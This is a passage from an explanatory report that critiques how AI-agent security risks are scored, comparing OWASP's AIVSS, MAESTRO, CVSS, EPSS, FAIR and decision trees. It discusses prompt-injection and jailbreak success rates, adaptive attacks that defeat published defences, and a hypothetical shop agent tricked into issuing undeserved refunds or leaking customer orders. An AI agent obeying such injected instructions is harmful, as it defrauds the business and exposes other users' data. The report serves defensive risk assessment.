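OWASP's warning against averaging final scores also applies to its own formula, which adds ten factors and divides by ten. The factors are ordinal too, because the definitions don't make "partial" exactly half of "full". For example, an agent with memory for one session does not obviously pose half the persistence risk of one that remembers for years.

The relabelling test shows how much the results depend on scoring "partial" as 0.5. The table shows four of OWASP's examples recalculated with "partial" set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and everything else unchanged.

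| Example | Partial = 0.3 | Partial = 0.5 | Partial = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascading failures | 9.1 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Identity impersonation | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Memory manipulation | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Goal manipulation | 6.9 | 7.1 | 7.2 |

Threat rankings and levels can change even when the assessors' judgments of the agents stay the same. With a value of 0.3, cascading failures rank below identity impersonation instead of above it, and goal manipulation drops to medium. With a value of 0.7, memory manipulation becomes critical.

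The statistical objection is the same whether scores are averaged across findings or factors are combined within a single finding. OWASP could reply that its warning concerns only averages across findings. Those averages do have a practical problem of their own, because they can hide one critical flaw among many minor ones. A better reply would be that the sum is a rough formula and only the resulting ranking matters, as Mell and colleagues argue for CVSS. OWASP would then need an independent expert ranking to compare with its own.

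The formula also treats CVSS scores as distances when it subtracts them from 10. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the specification for version 4.0, experts first ranked 270 groups of flaws by severity and decided where each level begins. The designers then fitted the groups in each level into the scores available there, such as the 11 scores from 9.0 to 10.0. So the gap between two scores depends partly on how many groups are in a level. If this process had given the goal-manipulation flaw 1.7 instead of 2.1, the flaw would still be low in CVSS, but its AIVSS score would be 6.9 and its level medium.

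### Differences within a level and across a boundary

OWASP advises assessors to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent. It also says that differences that cross a boundary between levels, such as 6.8 and 7.2, "remain meaningful" and that assessors should act on them.

The first half is good advice because it discourages people from reading too much into a decimal, but the second half doesn't follow from it. If the scores are too rough to distinguish 9.4 from 9.7, they are probably too rough to distinguish 6.8 from 7.2, which are only slightly further apart. The rule also puts 7.0 and 8.9 in the same level but separates 8.9 from 9.0. In the study by Mell and colleagues, the one combination that changed level scored 6.8 under the CVSS formula and 7.2 under the scores that fitted the experts' ranking, so the formula alone can produce a gap of this size. Assessors can produce one too, since Wunder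 and colleagues found that experienced CVSS users often choose different answers for the same flaw.

Organisations need cut-offs because a team that can fix only some flaws this week has to draw a line somewhere, and flaws just above and just below it will always be similar. A fixed line is also harder to dispute than a manager's preference. But using a cut-off to decide what to fix doesn't make the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 any more meaningful. A sensible team would recheck any flaw that could cross the line if its score on one factor changed by half a step.

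The boundaries between severity levels have a weak basis in AIVSS. OWASP adopted them from CVSS for consistency, although the uplift raises most scores and OWASP warns that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable. Nobody appears to have asked experts whether flaws with an AIVSS score of 9.0 should be rated critical or high.

A method that never calculates with the ratings avoids these problems. *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* (Spring, Householder and colleagues, 2021) presents one such method, a decision tree. The user answers questions in words, and each path through the tree leads to an action instead of a number. Relabelling can't change the outcome because there are no numbers to relabel, but assessors can still disagree about the answers. OWASP is working on a version of this method to use alongside AIVSS.

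### When half of "critical" equals "medium"

OWASP suggests that organisations look for threats with MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance that divides an AI agent system into seven layers, before they score them with AIVSS. A guide to the framework, MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, has its own way of combining ratings. The assessor finds a risk level in a matrix of severity and likelihood, turns it into a number from 1 for low to 4 for critical, and adjusts it for defences:

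effective risk = risk level × (1 − implementation status)

The implementation status is 0 for no defence, 0.5 for a partial one and 1 for a complete one. A critical threat with a partial defence therefore scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, which is the guide's value for medium.

The matrix passes both checks described earlier, because no critical cell touches a low one and the column for unlikely threats contains no critical cell. The problem arises when the guide numbers the levels, because what counts as half of "critical" depends entirely on the numbers assigned.

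| Low, medium, high, critical | Half of critical | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | Medium |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.5 | Between medium and high |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.5 | Between low and medium |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 | High |

The last row would be reasonable if each level were twice as bad as the one below. The guide gives no reason to prefer its own numbering, and the choice affects how soon teams must act. Under the guide, teams must block deployment until they have dealt with a critical risk, but they can leave a medium one until later in the quarter.

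A defence counts as partial even if nobody has tested it. Suppose an attacker could steal an agent's password and take over a company's accounting system, a threat rated critical. If an engineer installs an untested filter, the effective risk falls to 2, and the threat ranks below every high risk without a defence, whether or not the filter works.

An assessor following the guide may also count the same defence twice. The guide defines likelihood as the chance of exploitation "given current controls", so the chosen level should already reflect any defences in place. For a high-severity threat, a filter that reduces the likelihood from "likely" to "possible" lowers the risk from critical (4) to high (3). Halving the result for the same filter then gives 1.5, between low and medium.

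The guide calls the formula "a starting point for prioritization" and asks teams to assess the remaining risk separately. It notes that even a threat with an effective risk of 0 may still be dangerous if its defence rests on a false assumption. But it recommends the calculated number for automated dashboards, where readers are least likely to see that warning.

MAESTRO and AIVSS, which OWASP suggests using together, also differ greatly in how much they lower a score for defences. MAESTRO's formula halves the risk for a partial defence and removes all of it for a complete one. AIVSS removes 17% for a partial defence and never more than 33%, because OWASP doubts that any defence can fully contain an agent. The same untested filter could therefore turn a critical threat into a medium one in MAESTRO, while in AIVSS it would lower a score of 9.9 only to 8.2, which is still high.

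## Testing scores against the results of attacks

AIVSS and MAESTRO disagree about how much a defence should lower a score. The results of real attacks could settle this only if the scores predicted something definite. "Medium" means only that a threat ranks above "low" and below "high", so no record of attacks can prove it wrong.

### Naming an event and a period

Ben gave the furniture shop's agent 0.5 for prompt injection. Before anyone can test that number, they have to decide what it is the probability of. The next attempt to trick the agent may have a 5% chance of producing an undeserved refund. The chance of at least one such refund in the next year could be close to 100%, while the chance that these refunds cost the shop more than $10,000 that year might be below 1%. Ben's 0.5 is compatible with all three probabilities because he specified neither an event nor a period.

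Of the four readings of a score described earlier, only the probability of a successful attack can be calibrated. Some items in early AIVSS, such as "Robustness Certification", do not describe an event, so they would need rewriting before anyone could read their scores as probabilities.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose an assessor estimates the probability that an attacker will hijack a chatbot at least once in the next 30 days. She gives each of 200 chatbots a probability of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, waits 30 days and counts how many were hijacked.

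| Forecast | Chatbots | Hijacked | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Her forecasts are badly calibrated, since each is far above the observed frequency. Chance is unlikely to explain the differences. In the last group, 20 of 40 chatbots were hijacked, so the true rate is probably between 34% and 66%, well below the 80% she forecast.

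The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the hijacking happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Testing how well the forecasts rank chatbots by risk requires a separate measure, such as the chance that a randomly picked hijacked chatbot had a higher forecast than a randomly picked chatbot that nobody hijacked, with ties counting as half.

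| Forecasts | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, as the assessor gave them | 0.193 | 0.72 |
| 0.225 for every chatbot, the overall rate | 0.174 | 0.50 |
| 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50, the observed frequencies | 0.151 | 0.72 |

The assessor's forecasts have a worse Brier score than a single number used for every chatbot, although a single number cannot rank them. Replacing her three numbers with the observed frequencies corrects the calibration without changing the ranking. A scheme that ranks systems well can therefore provide probabilities once someone has counted the results of attacks. The new numbers would still need a test on other chatbots, because they come from the same outcomes they are supposed to predict.

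### FAIR: the chance that an attack causes a loss

One established method already defines vulnerability as a probability. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which Jack Jones developed and the standards body The Open Group publishes, estimates cyber risk in money. In FAIR, vulnerability is the probability that a threat event, such as an attempted attack, becomes a loss event. Newer FAIR documents call it susceptibility, which avoids confusion with the everyday sense of a flaw in a program. The central formula is:

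loss events per year = threat events per year × vulnerability

If people try to trick the furniture shop's agent 200 times a year and 5% of attempts succeed, the shop should expect about 10 undeserved refunds a year. At no more than $100 each, these cost at most $1,000 a year, so a defence that halves the success rate is worth at most $500 a year. Multiplying by 0.5 makes sense here, unlike in the MAESTRO guide, where half of "critical" had no fixed meaning.

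The 5% is uncertain, because two successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%, or between 1 and 34 refunds a year. FAIR analysts therefore enter ranges instead of single numbers, and a computer draws values from those ranges thousands of times to produce a range of possible losses. When nobody has tested the system, experts estimate the probability by comparing the skill of likely attackers with the strength of the defences. Those estimates can be as wrong as any AIVSS score, but they have the advantage that the shop can check them at the end of the year by counting its undeserved refunds.

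### EPSS: the chance that somebody tries

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the largest working example of a 0-to-1 security score tied to a specific event and time period. For every published software flaw, it estimates the probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, publishes new scores daily.

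The fullest public account is *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), which covers version 3. Four organisations supplied records from networks of intrusion detectors and decoy machines. From July 2016 to the end of 2022, these sensors produced 6.4 million observations, each recording that somebody tried to exploit a particular flaw on a particular date. The observations covered 12,243 of the 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%. The researchers trained a model on 1,477 facts about each flaw, including its age, its vendor, its CVSS answers and whether anyone had published code that exploits it. They chose a 30-day prediction window because most companies install patches about once a month.

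EPSS's developers tested the model by training it on a year of data ending in October 2022, making forecasts on 1 December and checking them against the following 30 days. Predicted and observed frequencies matched closely, and the Brier score was 0.0162. That score makes the model look somewhat better than it is, because low Brier scores are easy to get when an event is rare. Almost 8,000 flaws, about 4% of the total, had exploitation activity that month, so a forecast of 4% for every flaw would have scored 0.04. EPSS's error was about 60% lower than that, which is still a strong result.

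The current version, EPSS v5, came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. According to *EPSS V5 Is Here*, the announcement from Empirical Security, which builds the model, v5 scored 0.633 and v4 scored 0.514 on the same data. The scores measure ranking, with random guessing at about 0.025 and perfection at 1. The company also refined the calibration but gave no figure for it.

### CVSS as a predictor of exploitation

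Many organisations fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares this rule with an EPSS cut-off that has roughly the same coverage. The CVSS rule covered 74.6% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in the next 30 days, but it required fixing 50.7% of all scored flaws, and attackers tried to exploit only about 6% of the flaws it selected. The EPSS cut-off required fixing 6% of all scored flaws, and attackers tried to exploit 47% of the flaws it selected.

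The developers of EPSS ran that comparison, using the kind of sensor records their model is trained to predict. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a more independent test. They reconstructed the version 4 EPSS score and the CVSS score that each flaw had 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% of flaws under each system. They then checked which flaws the US government added over the next 180 days to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have used.

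| Flaws published in | Later added to KEV | In the EPSS list | In the CVSS list | CVSS list, depending on how ties break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 3 to 9 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 1 to 5 |

EPSS clearly performed best in the 2025 test. In the early 2026 test, the ranking depended on how the researchers broke ties, and 11 cases are too few to conclude much. The ties occur because CVSS is coarse and gives many flaws the same score. In the 2025 test, 1,678 of the 1,919 flaws on the CVSS list scored 9.8, so the date of publication determined which flaws with that score were included. AIVSS would have the same problem if many agents scored 9.7 or 9.9.

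A "critical" CVSS score is therefore poor evidence that an attack is coming, though CVSS was never meant as a forecast.

An EPSS score also changes in response to events, which a hand-assigned score usually doesn't. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw, CVE-2025-68613, whose EPSS score rose from 0.035 a week after publication to 0.638 at 30 days. The flaw entered the KEV catalog in March 2026.

### What EPSS leaves out

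More than half of the later KEV entries in the 2025 test appeared on neither list. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* found something similar: fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws it examined had ever had an EPSS score above 0.5 before they entered the catalog. This sounds like bad calibration, but it need not be. Suppose 100,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation and 500 flaws each have an 80% chance. Attackers will exploit about 1,000 from the first group and 400 from the second. About 71% of the exploited flaws will have had a score of 0.01, although every score was right. (A KEV listing is also a different event from the one EPSS predicts, so neither study tests its calibration.)

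Jacobs and colleagues count any recorded attempt to exploit a flaw, whether or not it works and whether or not the target even has the flaw. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, tells its security staff that the attempt can be against any system in the world. An EPSS score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that a particular company has a 90% chance of a break-in. In FAIR, vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds against one organisation's defences, which EPSS does not estimate. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) tries to connect the two by starting from EPSS and adding a survey of experts on how well local defences prevent exploitation. Without better information, it treats every level of effectiveness from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

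The sensor data is also incomplete, because sensors detect only attacks that someone has already programmed them to recognise. They mostly monitor machines that face the internet, so they record less of what happens to medical devices or industrial equipment. They also can't distinguish criminals from researchers.

EPSS's biggest limit for AI systems is that it scores only published flaws with a CVE identifier. A bug in a popular agent library can get one, but the furniture shop's weakness to cleverly written emails almost certainly won't, because it is specific to one company's combination of model, prompt and tools.

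### LEV: the chance that somebody already has

In May 2025 NIST published a proposal by Peter Mell and Jonathan Spring, who had earlier tested the CVSS formula, for a metric called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV). It looks backwards and estimates the probability that attackers have already exploited a flaw. The calculation takes the flaw's EPSS scores from successive 30-day windows and combines them:

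LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that the flaw was not exploited in one window, so the product is the chance that it was never exploited. A flaw that scored only 0.05 in each of 12 windows, about a year, gets 1 − 0.95¹², or 0.46, which is a nearly even chance of having been exploited. Mell and Spring presented LEV as a lower bound with an unknown margin of error, and NIST asked for partners with exploitation data to measure how well it works.

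### Attack success rates

For an AI system, the nearest thing to an outcome is usually the attack success rate from a test. It looks ready-made for a 0-to-1 scale, but the same test can support very different numbers. If each attempt on the furniture shop's agent has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

One assessor could honestly score the agent 0.05, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and another could score it 0.64, the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 20 attempts. On the early AIVSS scale, 0.05 would fall below the low band and 0.64 in the gap between medium and critical/high. Either score works in FAIR's formula as long as the frequency counts the matching unit, attempts or attackers. The shop can multiply 200 attempts by 0.05 to get 10 undeserved refunds, or multiply 10 attackers,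 each making 20 attempts, by 0.64 to get about 6 who succeed at least once.

The number of attempts is only one of the choices that a tester has to fix and report.

| Choice | Gives the shop's agent a lower rate | Gives it a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Sends messages from a published list | Studies each refusal and rewrites the message |
| Attempts | Each message counts separately | An attacker counts as successful after one success in 20 |
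| Task | Obtain a refund without an order | Obtain a rude poem |
| Success | The shop pays the money | The agent agrees to pay, but the output check stops it |
| System | The whole agent, with its filter and checks | The model alone |

A model developer usually publishes attack success rates for its model, perhaps with the developer's own safeguards in place. Those rates do not reflect the shop's filter and refund limit, so the shop cannot copy them directly into its own assessment.

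An attack's success rate can depend more on the attacker than on the system. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute tested an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute's testers then wrote new attacks for this agent, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The agent was the same in both tests, but an assessor who saw only the first result would have called it fairly secure.

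### When attempts are not independent

The figures Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 are unusually useful because they give the attack success rate for three different numbers of attempts. The security company Gray Swan ran the test on models from several developers, using only strong prompt injection attacks. The table compares two of the results with the rates expected if attempts were independent.

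| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, if independent | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, measured | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, if independent | 12.5% | 74% | Almost 100% |

The formula is roughly right at ten attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's success at a hundred, at least for Opus 4.5. This is probably because the average combines easy and hard cases. Suppose ten shops run similar agents. Nine never fall for any of an attacker's messages, and the tenth falls for half of them. The average success rate is 5% per attempt, as before. But after 20 attempts on each shop, the attacker has almost certainly tricked the tenth agent and none of the others, so the success rate is 10% instead of the 64% the formula predicts.

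Independence also fails when an attacker learns from each refusal. The attacker is then more likely to succeed on the twentieth attempt than on the first, and the formula underestimates the success rate. A tester who wants the success rate for 20 attempts should therefore run many trials of 20 attempts each, instead of calculating it from the success rate for one attempt.

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection when attackers can easily make many attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Andy Zou and colleagues, describes a public competition in spring 2025 in which participants made 1.8 million prompt injection attempts against 22 agents. Only about 3% of the attempts worked, yet nearly all the agents broke their rules in most of the scenarios within 10 to 100 attempts.

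### Why rates go out of date

These figures are at least a year old, and newer models have replaced the ones in the table. They still show how a rate depends on the test, but they should not be used to assess a system running in December 2026. A developer can change a model without changing the product name, and the shop can change its prompt at any time.

Attacks also improve. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Earlier papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Thermometer encoding had also failed against adapted attacks in 2018. A measured attack success rate is best read as a lower limit on what a better attacker could achieve.

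Empirical Security reported that version 3 of EPSS also became slightly less accurate over its two years of use, even with daily data. The EPSS developers noticed because they kept comparing forecasts with outcomes. A company that tests its agent only once, before launch, can't detect a similar decline because it has no later results to compare with its scores.

### Incident records

Unlike tests, which show what an attacker can do, incident records document actual attacks. The AI Incident Database, for example, collects cases of harm, largely from news reports, and the CVE list covers flaws in AI software as well as other software. Such records can prove that a type of attack happens outside the laboratory. They can also show how the attack unfolded and what damage it did, which helps an assessor judge severity.

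Incident databases cannot be used to calculate a probability, because nobody knows how many agents are in use. Fifty hijacked customer-service agents would imply a much higher risk if companies ran 1,000 such agents than if they ran a million. Many incidents never enter a database, either because the victim keeps quiet or because nobody notices. Journalists tend to report strange or embarrassing cases. If a new type of agent has no recorded incidents, that may only be because few people use it yet.

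OWASP tried to combine such records with expert opinion in its 2026 list of the ten main risks to applications built on language models, which is separate from the list of ten agent risks in AIVSS. When OWASP (2026) announced the list's success in September, founder Steve Wilson said the project had tested its members' ranking "against thousands of real-world incidents". The security company ReversingLabs reports that the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort by type of risk. The company also reports that the vote of practitioners counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter.

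With those weights, and with both measures on the same scale, a one-point lead in the vote cancels a three-point deficit in the incident record. Prompt injection, for example, stayed in first place despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Practitioners may worry about it too much, or the records may undercount it. A database may file a prompt injection that exposes customer data as a data leak, and a weakness that no vendor can patch may never get an entry. The incident data cannot show which explanation is right, which is a fair reason to give it the smaller weight.

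The vote and the record agreed best on excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system more power than it needs, which now ranks third. Even there, the evidence supports only a place in a ranking, not an estimate of how likely the furniture shop's agent is to misuse a refund tool. EPSS was trained on more than 800 times as many observations, collected by sensors that ran continuously.

### Proposals for probabilistic thresholds

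Developers of the most capable AI models face a related problem, since their safety frameworks define thresholds for unacceptable cyber risk mostly in words. Amazon's 2025 framework, for instance, treats a model as critical if it would give "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker looking for new flaws. Two evaluators could disagree about "material" just as Ana and Ben disagreed about "strong". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) reviewed such frameworks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* and found that many thresholds rest only on tests of a model's capability or on narrow scenarios, with weak links to evidence about real attacks.

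They propose calculating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each uncertain fact is a node, arrows show which facts influence which, and every node has a table of probabilities. They use phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up passwords, as their case study. A very small invented network shows the idea. Suppose 30% of phishing campaigns use messages tailored to the victim. Tailored campaigns succeed 20% of the time and generic ones 5%. The overall success rate is:

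0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.095

If a new AI model makes tailoring so cheap that 80% of campaigns are tailored, the success rate rises to 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.05, or 0.17. A government or developer could then base a threshold on that rise, for example by requiring extra safeguards for any model that would increase the success rate by more than half.

Researchers can also use the network to infer an attack's likely method from its result. Before the new model arrives, a successful campaign has a 63% chance of being a tailored one (0.06 ÷ 0.095), so each confirmed case changes the estimate of how attackers work. If the forecast of 17% turns out to be wrong, researchers can check each number behind it and find the one that caused the error, which they can't do with a single score of 0.5 for "some defenses".

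The weak point is the source of the numbers. If experts guess the 20% and the 80%, the result is still a guess, though its assumptions are visible. Jackson and colleagues accept that Bayesian networks have important limitations, and they offer a method for building thresholds without proposing a definitive threshold.

### What could calibrate the 0.67 in AIVSS

OWASP asks assessors to treat the 0.67 multiplier for strong defences as provisional until "empirical calibration" with data from organisations that use AIVSS. OWASP says it went no lower because even well-tested defences will miss something, but that reason would support 0.50 or 0.80 equally well.

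The promised data seems unlikely to settle the multiplier. Suppose a company reports that its defences cut the attack success rate from 40% to 4%. If AIVSS scores measured expected loss, the multiplier should be 0.10, because the company will suffer a tenth as many successful attacks. If they measured only how bad a successful attack is, and the defences do nothing to limit the damage, the multiplier should be 1.00. AIVSS mixes severity with exposure, so the right value presumably lies between the two, but attack data can't determine it until OWASP decides what the score should predict.

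OWASP could instead use the method that Mell and colleagues applied to CVSS. Experts would compare pairs of cases, such as a severe flaw behind strong defences and a moderate flaw with none, and the project would choose the multiplier that best reproduces their ranking. The multiplier, now 0.67, would then accurately summarise expert opinion. That is a better basis than it has now, though still weaker than the word "empirical" implies.

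The threat multiplier is easier to test because it concerns an event. OWASP scores a demonstrated attack almost as high as one already in use (0.97 against 1.00), arguing that prompt injections need no special skill and AI can quickly turn a demonstration into a weapon. The gap is wider for ordinary software. Jacobs and colleagues found that 60.5% of flaws with a ready-made attack in Metasploit, a widely used hacking toolkit, had at least one recorded exploitation attempt in the following 30 days. Agents may well be different, as OWASP argues. To find out, the project could record the date of each published demonstration against an agent and count how many lead to a real attack within a month.

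## Methods for making scores comparable across assessors

Good records of attacks on AI agents will take years to collect, but a company that employs both Ana and Ben has to compare their scores now. It can replace the score with questions that assessors are more likely to answer the same way, or keep the score and try to correct for differences between assessors.

### Decision trees

In Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the decision-tree method mentioned earlier, the assessor answers a few multiple-choice questions, and each combination of answers leads to an action. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute created it in 2019 with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, according to the agency's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. "Stakeholder-specific" means organisations with different responsibilities can use different trees,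 so a hospital and a software vendor may reach different decisions about the same flaw without either being wrong.

The institute's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has drafted a tree for AI agents, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, with three questions.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation: are attackers using the weakness? | None, public proof of concept, active |
| Agentic impact level: how much can the agent do? | Copilot, specialist, prime mover |
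| Systemic impact: how far could the damage spread? | Contained, significant, critical |

Suppose Ana scores the furniture shop's agent for prompt injection. She knows of no real attack on it, but she chooses "public proof of concept" because that category includes any weakness with a well-known method of exploitation, and prompt injection has one. The agent issues refunds without asking anybody, so she calls it a specialist, which has "significant autonomy within a defined domain". Each undeserved refund costs at most $100, so the impact is contained. These answers lead to "scheduled", meaning the shop should fix the weakness during regular maintenance. The other actions are "defer", "out-of-cycle" (sooner than usual) and "immediate".

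Ben calls the agent a copilot because it works within tight limits and cannot run code. His answers also lead to "scheduled", so the disagreement does not change the decision. It would if they both thought a hijacked agent could leak many customers' orders, which is a significant impact. Ana's answers would then lead to "out-of-cycle", while Ben's would still lead to "scheduled".

The three questions have 27 combinations of answers. If two assessors differ by one step on one answer, they reach different actions in 29 of the 54 possible cases and the same action in the other 25. When the actions differ, a reader can see which answer caused the difference, which is impossible if the assessors give only scores of 0.3 and 0.5.

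The GitHub user ahouseholder (2025), in *[WIP] AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, proposed the tree in November 2025, and it was still a draft in June 2026. Its introduction is a placeholder, and its definitions of the four actions only repeat their names. CERT/CC also recommends working out the agentic impact level from supporting tables instead of choosing it directly. Nine of the draft's twelve supporting questions closely match amplification factors in AIVSS 0.8, so assessors who follow this advice will face many of the same judgements. The three new questions concern planning, verification and the potential for deception. One table for twelve questions with three answers each would need 531,441 rows, so the draft splits the questions into three groups of four, which need 81 rows each.

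### What the SSVC pilot found

Nobody appears to have tested whether assessors agree when using the agent tree, but SSVC's designers ran such a test on an early version of their trees for ordinary software. CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees* describes how six analysts, five of whom had designed the method, judged nine flaws, once as the software's supplier and once as an organisation using it. They all worked from the same information sheets, so they could not disagree because one had found a fact that another had missed.

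The table shows their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two assessors.

| Question or result | Number of options | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 3 | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 2 | 0.68 |
| Exposure of the system | 3 | 0.48 |
| Value of the supplier's portfolio | 2 | 0.26 |
| Impact on the organisation's mission | 5 | 0.15 |
| Impact on safety | 5 | 0.12 |
| Result for organisations using the software | 4 | 0.30 |
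| Result for suppliers | 4 | 0.23 |

The analysts agreed well on whether attackers were exploiting a flaw, which they could read off the information sheet, but poorly on how much harm the flaw could do to safety or the organisation. The low figures are partly due to Fleiss' kappa, which, like ordinary kappa, counts neighbouring answers as full disagreement. On safety, no two analysts were more than two steps apart out of a possible four.

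Other features of the pilot probably made agreement look better than it would be elsewhere. Before CERT/CC calculated kappa, the analysts discussed their differences and could change their answers. The designers also shared unwritten assumptions, two of which became apparent only because of the sixth analyst.

The pilot still showed which questions to fix. The designers dropped the portfolio question, added advice on judging safety and mission impact, and moved exploitation to the start of the tree. They did not repeat the test with the new wording. OWASP could run a similar pilot on the ten amplification factors with a handful of agents, and should recruit more outsiders.

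SSVC can also change which flaw an organisation fixes first. A flaw in an insulin pump had a CVSS score of 5.3, but the analysts' usual answers led to "out-of-cycle" because somebody had published an attack and the possible harm to patients was serious. A flaw in a treasury program scored 8.8 but got the less urgent "scheduled".

Ranking flaws without arithmetic can still produce a poor order. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a tool that only sorts, puts flaws in agents with a confirmed risk factor first, followed by flaws in agents with inconclusive assessments and then flaws in unevaluated agents. It sorts by CVSS severity only within each group, so a medium flaw in an evaluated agent comes before a critical flaw in an unevaluated one. A team could therefore move its worst flaw down the list by not assessing the agent.

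### Categories defined by consequence

Another way to avoid decimals is to define each severity level by what the attacker gains. Microsoft does this for weaknesses in its own AI systems.

| Weakness | Consequence or condition | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The attacker takes another user's data or acts with that user's privileges, and the user does nothing | Critical |
| Prompt injection | The same, but the user has to click at least once | Important |
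| Prompt injection | The attacker only influences the model's output | Content issue, which Microsoft handles separately |
| Data poisoning | The model's decisions or output affect other users | Critical |
| Data poisoning | They affect only the attacker | Low |
| Model stealing | The model is confidential | Critical |
| Model stealing | The model is public | Low |

These categories would settle the earlier disagreement about the recipe chatbot, because both assessors would have to start with the consequence. It is also much easier to check whether the victim must click than whether a defence is "strong".

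Such a list does not clearly cover every attack on the furniture shop. An emailed prompt injection is a critical weakness if it makes the agent reveal another customer's order, but a content issue if it makes the agent write a rude poem. The most likely attack on the shop, in which the attacker obtains an undeserved refund for himself, has no clear category because he has neither taken another user's data nor acted for another user. Microsoft wrote the list for its own products, so a shop would need to add a line for theft from the business.

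Assessors using Microsoft's table must also use some judgement. Attacks that infer a model's training data count only if the attacker can reach a "sufficient" level of confidence, and Microsoft considers ease of exploitation as well as the consequence. The table has no figures on how often two assessors choose the same class.

In 2026, Anthropic drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The assessor scores how much a jailbreak helps attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The sum of these scores determines a level from 0 to 4. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, but adding four ordinal scores does not ensure this. A jailbreak that offers little help can also gain points for being easy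 to find, although one that offers no help always gets level 0.

Anthropic's worked examples are better designed than those in early AIVSS. Three of them imagine a jailbroken model finding Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. Two are set in December 2021, and Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw then. In the third, set today, every scanner detects it, so the level drops to 0. The model does the same thing in all three, so an assessor can see that the level depends on what attackers could already do.

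### Assessor training

In frame-of-reference training, assessors learn a shared standard by practising on cases. John Bernardin and M. Ronald Buckley proposed it in 1981 as an alternative to lectures that only warned raters about common errors, which had given inconsistent results. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), the ultimate goal is for raters to share the same idea of good and bad performance. A session for AIVSS could work like this:

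1. The trainer explains each item and describes systems at several levels.
2. Ana, Ben and their colleagues score a practice case alone.
3. The trainer reveals the reference score and the reasons for it.
4. The assessors discuss why their scores differed, then repeat the exercise with a new case.

If the furniture shop's agent were a practice case, the trainer would have to say whether two out of three controls count as strong defences. Ana and Ben could then apply the same rule to the next agent.

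Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012), in *Rater training revisited*, combined more than four times as many studies as an earlier meta-analysis and found that frame-of-reference training improves rating accuracy. Most of this research concerns ratings of employees, and its findings do not always carry over to other settings. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive the training or no training before they assessed trainees' stitching and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect, though a trial of this size could easily miss a modest one.

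Practice seems to be the most important part of rater training. In one experiment with a stricter control group than usual, practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on them improved it further. Teaching the content of the standards improved agreement between raters but not their accuracy.

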